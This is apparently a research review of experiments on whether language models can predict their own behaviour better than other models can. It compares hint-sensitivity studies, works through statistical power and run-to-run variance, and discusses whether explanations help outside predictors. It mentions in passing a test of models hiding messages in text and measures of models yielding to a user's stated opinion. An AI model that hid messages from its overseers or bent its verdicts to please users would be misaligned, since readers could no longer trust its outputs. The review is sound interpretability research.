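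After this training, the correlation between Llama's predicted and actual acquiescence gaps in held-out categories rose from 0.47 to 0.84, and DeepSeek's rose from −0.12 to 0.58. The researchers didn't train another model on the same differences, so it is unclear how much another model could have learned from them. Adding one would make this a self-prediction experiment that uses every question, and general knowledge of AI systems wouldn't help either predictor much.

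## Reading a gap or a null result

Two experiments can test similar questions on the same two models and give different results on whether either model has an advantage in predicting itself. This has happened in the hint setting, where researchers add a cue such as "Hint: The answer is B" to a prompt and a predictor judges whether removing the cue would change the target's answer.

### Three tests of what changes an answer

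Li and colleagues found an advantage in the hint setting with Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. *Would this change your answer?* used the same two models and found no advantage when the predictors judged many other kinds of edit. Binder and colleagues had already found none on a related question, whether Llama 70B would change its answer if a user asked "Are you sure?"

| | Binder and colleagues | Li and colleagues | *Would this change your answer?* |
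|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 70B as target, GPT-4o as outsider | Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, in both directions | The same pair, in both directions |
| Data | Tested on held-out datasets | 12,642 training and 1,395 test questions per target | 23,944 training claims per target; 1,497 test claims about Qwen and 1,392 about Llama |
| Breadth | One follow-up question | One hint wording per target, all on MMLU questions | Many kinds of edit, mostly to real chatbot conversations |
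| Label | Whether the answer changes | Whether the answer changes, and the answer without the hint | Whether an edit changes how often a behaviour occurs |
| Self-trained | 74.5% | Qwen 83.4%, Llama 63.8% | No better than cross-trained |
| Cross-trained | 76.5% | On Qwen 58.1%, on Llama 56.7% | Matches self-trained |

The claims in *Would this change your answer?* come from an AI agent that looks for unexpected behaviour in a target model's replies and then tests what causes it. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of the function randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 replies. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. A claim that an edit matters counts as true if the edit changes the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and false if the change is 15 points or less. The researchers leave out effects in between.

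### How the tests differ

The percentages for Li and colleagues require a predictor to get two things right, whether the answer changes and what it would be without the hint. They also scored each part separately. The first row below gives F1 scores averaged over the "changed" and "unchanged" cases, and the other two give percentages correct:

| Measure | Qwen on Qwen | Llama on Qwen | Llama on Llama | Qwen on Llama |
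|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer changes | 87.0 | 70.5 | 74.2 | 71.3 |
| The answer without the hint | 90.6 | 71.6 | 75.3 | 67.8 |
| Both | 83.4 | 58.1 | 63.8 | 56.7 |

With Llama as the target, the self-prediction advantage is 7.1 points when both parts count but only 2.9 points on whether the answer changes. The other two studies used only that yes/no question. Two predictors can agree that an answer would change while expecting different new answers, so a yes/no question is less able to detect an advantage. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen's advantage on the yes/no part is still 16.5 points.

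The hint wording also differed between the two targets. Qwen's prompt included "Hint: The answer is B", while Llama's gave B as the answer to a previous, unrelated question. Li and colleagues chose the wordings so that each target would have enough changed and unchanged answers. Qwen's answer changed on 67% of test questions and Llama's on 37%. But if one model is better at predicting the effect of a direct hint and the other at predicting the effect of an irrelevant one, swapping the roles no longer cancels the difference in skill. Using both wordings with both targets would fix this.

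In *Would this change your answer?*, the predictor sees the target's reply to the original prompt. Li and colleagues showed their predictors the question and the hint but not the target's reply. Seeing the reply gives a cross-predictor direct evidence of how the target responds to that item, which should shrink any self-prediction advantage. Researchers could test this by hiding the reply from both predictors.

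The behaviours also differ in length. In the hint setting, a self-trained model can work out and report which letter it would choose without the hint, though a close relative might do this equally well. A claim about a long reply is harder to check this way. Binder and colleagues found that most models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when they had to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character or the length of a response. They suggest that a model can't simulate that much text before it writes its first token.

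Finally, the test claims in *Would this change your answer?* had to pass filters meant to remove effects with no apparent cause, such as a small edit that changes a story's protagonist from "Sarah" to "Anna". The filters are sensible in a dataset for judging explanations, but they could remove the items on which a self-prediction advantage would be largest, because a model's unexplained quirks may be what an outsider finds hardest to predict. The researchers say their overall conclusions don't change without the filters. Comparing the self-trained and cross-trained models on the removed claims alone would be a more direct check.

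### Explanations for the disagreement

*Would this change your answer?* offers two possible explanations, one of which is that privileged access is fragile and appears only in some setups. The null result on "Are you sure?" supports this, because the task is narrow and still showed no advantage.

The other possible explanation is that a broad task needs more data. Both predictors may have to learn the target's general habits before the self-trained model can learn to use any private information. The 12,642 examples in the hint setting all concern one kind of edit, while the 23,944 claims concern at least 5,986 different behaviours, since the researchers took at most four claims from each investigation. Both models might therefore still be learning the general habits when training ends.

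Existing evidence gives this second explanation little support. Li and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen to describe Llama's internal features. On three of four measures, Llama's lead over Qwen was larger with 0.8% of the training data than with all of it, and on the fourth it was about the same. If private information were learned last, we would expect the lead to start small and grow. However, describing features is a different task from self-prediction, and the model doing it receives the feature as part of its input.

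A third explanation is that the self-trained model can simulate a one-letter answer but not a long reply. This fits the results on film reviews and stories, but nobody has tested it on the hint dispute. The three explanations predict different results if researchers vary the data, the breadth or the length of the replies:

| Change to the broad experiment | Fragile effect | General habits come first | Long replies are hard to simulate |
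|---|---|---|---|
| More examples, same range of edits | No steady trend | A gap opens and grows | No gap |
| Same number of examples, fewer kinds of edit | No steady trend | A gap opens | No gap if replies stay long |
| Same range of edits, one-letter answers | No steady trend | No gap at this data size | A gap opens |

"Fragile" is the least useful of the three because it fits almost any pattern. It becomes testable only when someone says what breaks the effect, such as a new hint wording, another pair of models or a different random seed.

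Varying breadth also changes what the test measures, so researchers should score every trained model on the same narrow test as well as on the broad one. If a model trained on broad data showed an advantage on one-letter hint questions but none on long replies, that would count against the idea that it was still learning general habits.

### How small a gap a test can detect

A null result depends on the size of the test. Suppose two predictors are each about 70% accurate on the 1,497 claims about Qwen. If we treat their scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is

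$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3}{1497}} = 0.0167$$

or 1.67 percentage points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times this, or about 3.3 points. If the two predictors had the same measured accuracy, the data would be compatible with a true advantage of up to 3.3 points for either.

This calculation ignores the fact that both predictors answer the same questions. Items that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference between them. Let $b$ be the share of items that only the self-trained model gets right, and $c$ the share that only the cross-trained model gets right. The advantage is $b - c$, and its standard error is

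$$\sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b-c)^2}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of items. With equal accuracy, the margins for 1,497 items are:

| Items that only one predictor gets right | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| 42% (independent predictors) | 3.3 points |
| 20% | 2.3 points |
| 10% | 1.6 points |

The paired calculation requires no extra experiments, but readers can't do it from the two published accuracies alone. Researchers should therefore publish $b$ and $c$, or the individual predictions.

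A test with a 2.3-point margin of error won't reliably detect an advantage of that size. If the true advantage were 2 points and exactly one of the two predictors was right on 20% of items, a test with 1,497 items would find a significant difference about 41% of the time. Raising that to 80% would require either a true advantage of about 3.2 points or a test with about 3,900 items.

These figures also hold only if the items are independent. Up to four claims in *Would this change your answer?* can come from the same investigation, and a predictor that misunderstands one behaviour may get all of them wrong. Resampling whole investigations instead of single claims would give a more accurate and probably wider interval.

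### Variation between training runs

Confidence intervals calculated from test items show how much the result might change with other items, with the two trained models held fixed. Training the same model again with another random seed would probably change its accuracy a little, and adding test items does not measure that variation.

Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of accuracy between runs, and $k$ the number of runs for each predictor. If the runs are independent and vary equally for both predictors, the standard error of the average advantage is roughly

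$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_{\text{items}}^2 + \frac{2\sigma^2}{k}}$$

In the paired example with 20% of items in dispute, $\mathrm{SE}_{\text{items}}$ is 1.16 points. If $\sigma$ is 1.5 points, the margin with one run per predictor is 4.7 points instead of 2.3. Unlimited test items would only reduce it to 4.2, while five runs per predictor would reduce it to 2.9. In practice, researchers must also estimate $\sigma$ from the runs, which widens the interval further.

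None of the three studies mentions repeat runs for these comparisons, so each accuracy probably comes from one trained model. On a test of hiding messages in text, Binder and colleagues found that self-prediction training improved GPT-4o's score by 1 point over 4,000 samples. They dismissed this as insignificant because of other sources of variance, such as differences between fine-tuning runs. The same caution applies to GPT-3.5's self-prediction advantage of 0.8 points, which they report as statistically significant.

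The closest thing to evidence of how much runs vary in these experiments is that GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama 70B was 31.8% in the main comparison but levelled off at 35.2% in the data-scaling test. If the difference came entirely from variation between two runs of the same training, it would suggest a $\sigma$ of about 2.4 points. However, two runs are too few for a good estimate, and the analyses may have differed in other ways.

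Qwen's 25.3-point advantage in the hint setting is far too large to be noise of this kind. Llama's 7.1-point advantage is less certain. Given the standard errors Li and colleagues report, it falls within the 95% margin if $\sigma$ exceeds about 2.2 points. Their significance tests for Llama don't resolve this uncertainty, because they compare one predictor on two targets instead of two predictors on one target.

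### What a null result can show

A null result can put an upper limit on the self-prediction advantage in that experiment. Researchers should decide beforehand how large an advantage would matter, such as 5 points, and then check whether the whole confidence interval lies below that threshold. A finding of "no significant difference" is much weaker evidence, since a test with a small enough sample will almost always produce it.

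*Would this change your answer?* uses a large enough test that, if its measured gaps are close to zero, an advantage as large as Qwen's 25 points is very unlikely on the broad task. The test can't rule out a 2-point advantage, and without repeat runs it may not rule out a 4-point one.

The result from Binder and colleagues is less informative because it covers only one direction, so a difference in general skill could hide a self-prediction advantage. If GPT-4o were 5 points better at judging whether a model will back down, its 2-point lead would hide a 3-point self-prediction advantage for Llama.

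A null result also means little if the two models behave alike. Researchers could check this by trying each edit on both Qwen and Llama and counting how often the effect is the same.

Researchers could also add a positive control by training the same predictors on a mixture of broad claims and hint questions, then looking for the advantage that Li and colleagues found. If it appeared on the hints but not on the broad claims, the null result on the claims would be hard to attribute to the training method. The hint tests in *Would this change your answer?* have 300 cases per dataset, which gives an unpaired margin of about 7.3 points at 70% accuracy. A test of that size would detect an advantage like Qwen's but might miss one like Llama's.

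The study also gave the transcripts to Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model that had no training on the targets' behaviour. All four trained models approached or matched it on the broad claims, so their training may have mostly taught them to read a transcript as well as a strong model does, which any capable model could learn. But beating Opus wouldn't have demonstrated privileged access. In a test of whether a user's opinion had swayed the target's verdict on a Reddit post, the self-trained Qwen was right about 86.5% of the time and Opus 77.5%. That lead could come from Qwen's training on thousands of records of its own behaviour, which Opus had not seen.

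Even a precise null result from a well-designed test shows only that this training didn't teach the model to report the information, which the model may still have.

### Explanations that help another model

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* finds a small self-advantage without training any model. It asks 18 models to make yes/no judgements, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain them. A separate predictor sees a model's answer and guesses how that model would answer a similar case, first without the explanation and then with it. The study uses 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets. In six of the datasets, the paired cases differ in at most two features.

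The study's score, $G$, is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. For Gemma 3 27B, explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 71.0% to 81.1%, which is 10.1 of a possible 29.0 points, so $G$ is 0.35. The researchers then replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. These are the scores in per cent, averaged over the three strongest models in each family:

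| Target family | Own explanation | Another family's explanation | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2 | 31.2 | 3.0 (2.1 to 3.8) |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0 | 33.2 | 1.7 (0.9 to 2.6) |
| GPT-5 | 35.9 | 31.7 | 4.3 (3.5 to 5.0) |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2 | 28.0 | 2.3 (1.6 to 2.9) |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9 | 30.2 | 2.7 (1.8 to 3.6) |

The differences are consistent but small. Since the predictors were wrong on nearly 30% of cases without an explanation, a difference of 1.7 to 4.3 points in $G$ is only about 0.5 to 1.2 points of accuracy. With differences that small, the choice of predictors could affect the result. The study's formula leaves out predictors from the explainer's family, so it scores the two kinds of explanation using partly different predictors. The predictors' accuracy with explanations ranges from 77% to 84%.

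Most of these models write out reasoning before they answer. A model could then explain its answer without any access to its internal states, by summarising text that it can see and the outside model can't. Gemma 3 doesn't reason this way but still has an advantage of 1.7 points, which the researchers take as evidence of an introspection effect. The advantage falls to 0.8 points (0.1 to 1.4) when they include all four Gemma models. When they turned reasoning off in two other models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept an advantage of 3.4 points and GPT-5.2 kept one of 8.9 points, so visible reasoning isn't the whole explanation.

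The researchers randomly varied whether a model gave its answer or its explanation first. Text can also help when the explanation comes first, because it can then influence the answer as written reasoning does, even in Gemma. Comparing the two orders would show whether the advantage remains when the model answers first.

The study doesn't control for resemblance either, since all the outside explainers come from other families. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2 emphasised the employee's short time at the company, while Claude cited low salary, a junior position, age and education. When the researchers changed the employee's education and time at the company, the two models gave different answers. All five predictors were right when given the target's own explanation and wrong when given the other model's.

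This shows that the explanations contained useful information about how each model decides. But the outside model was explaining its own answer, not the target's. An outside model cross-trained on many of the target's decisions might have written a better explanation, and researchers could test this by training one.
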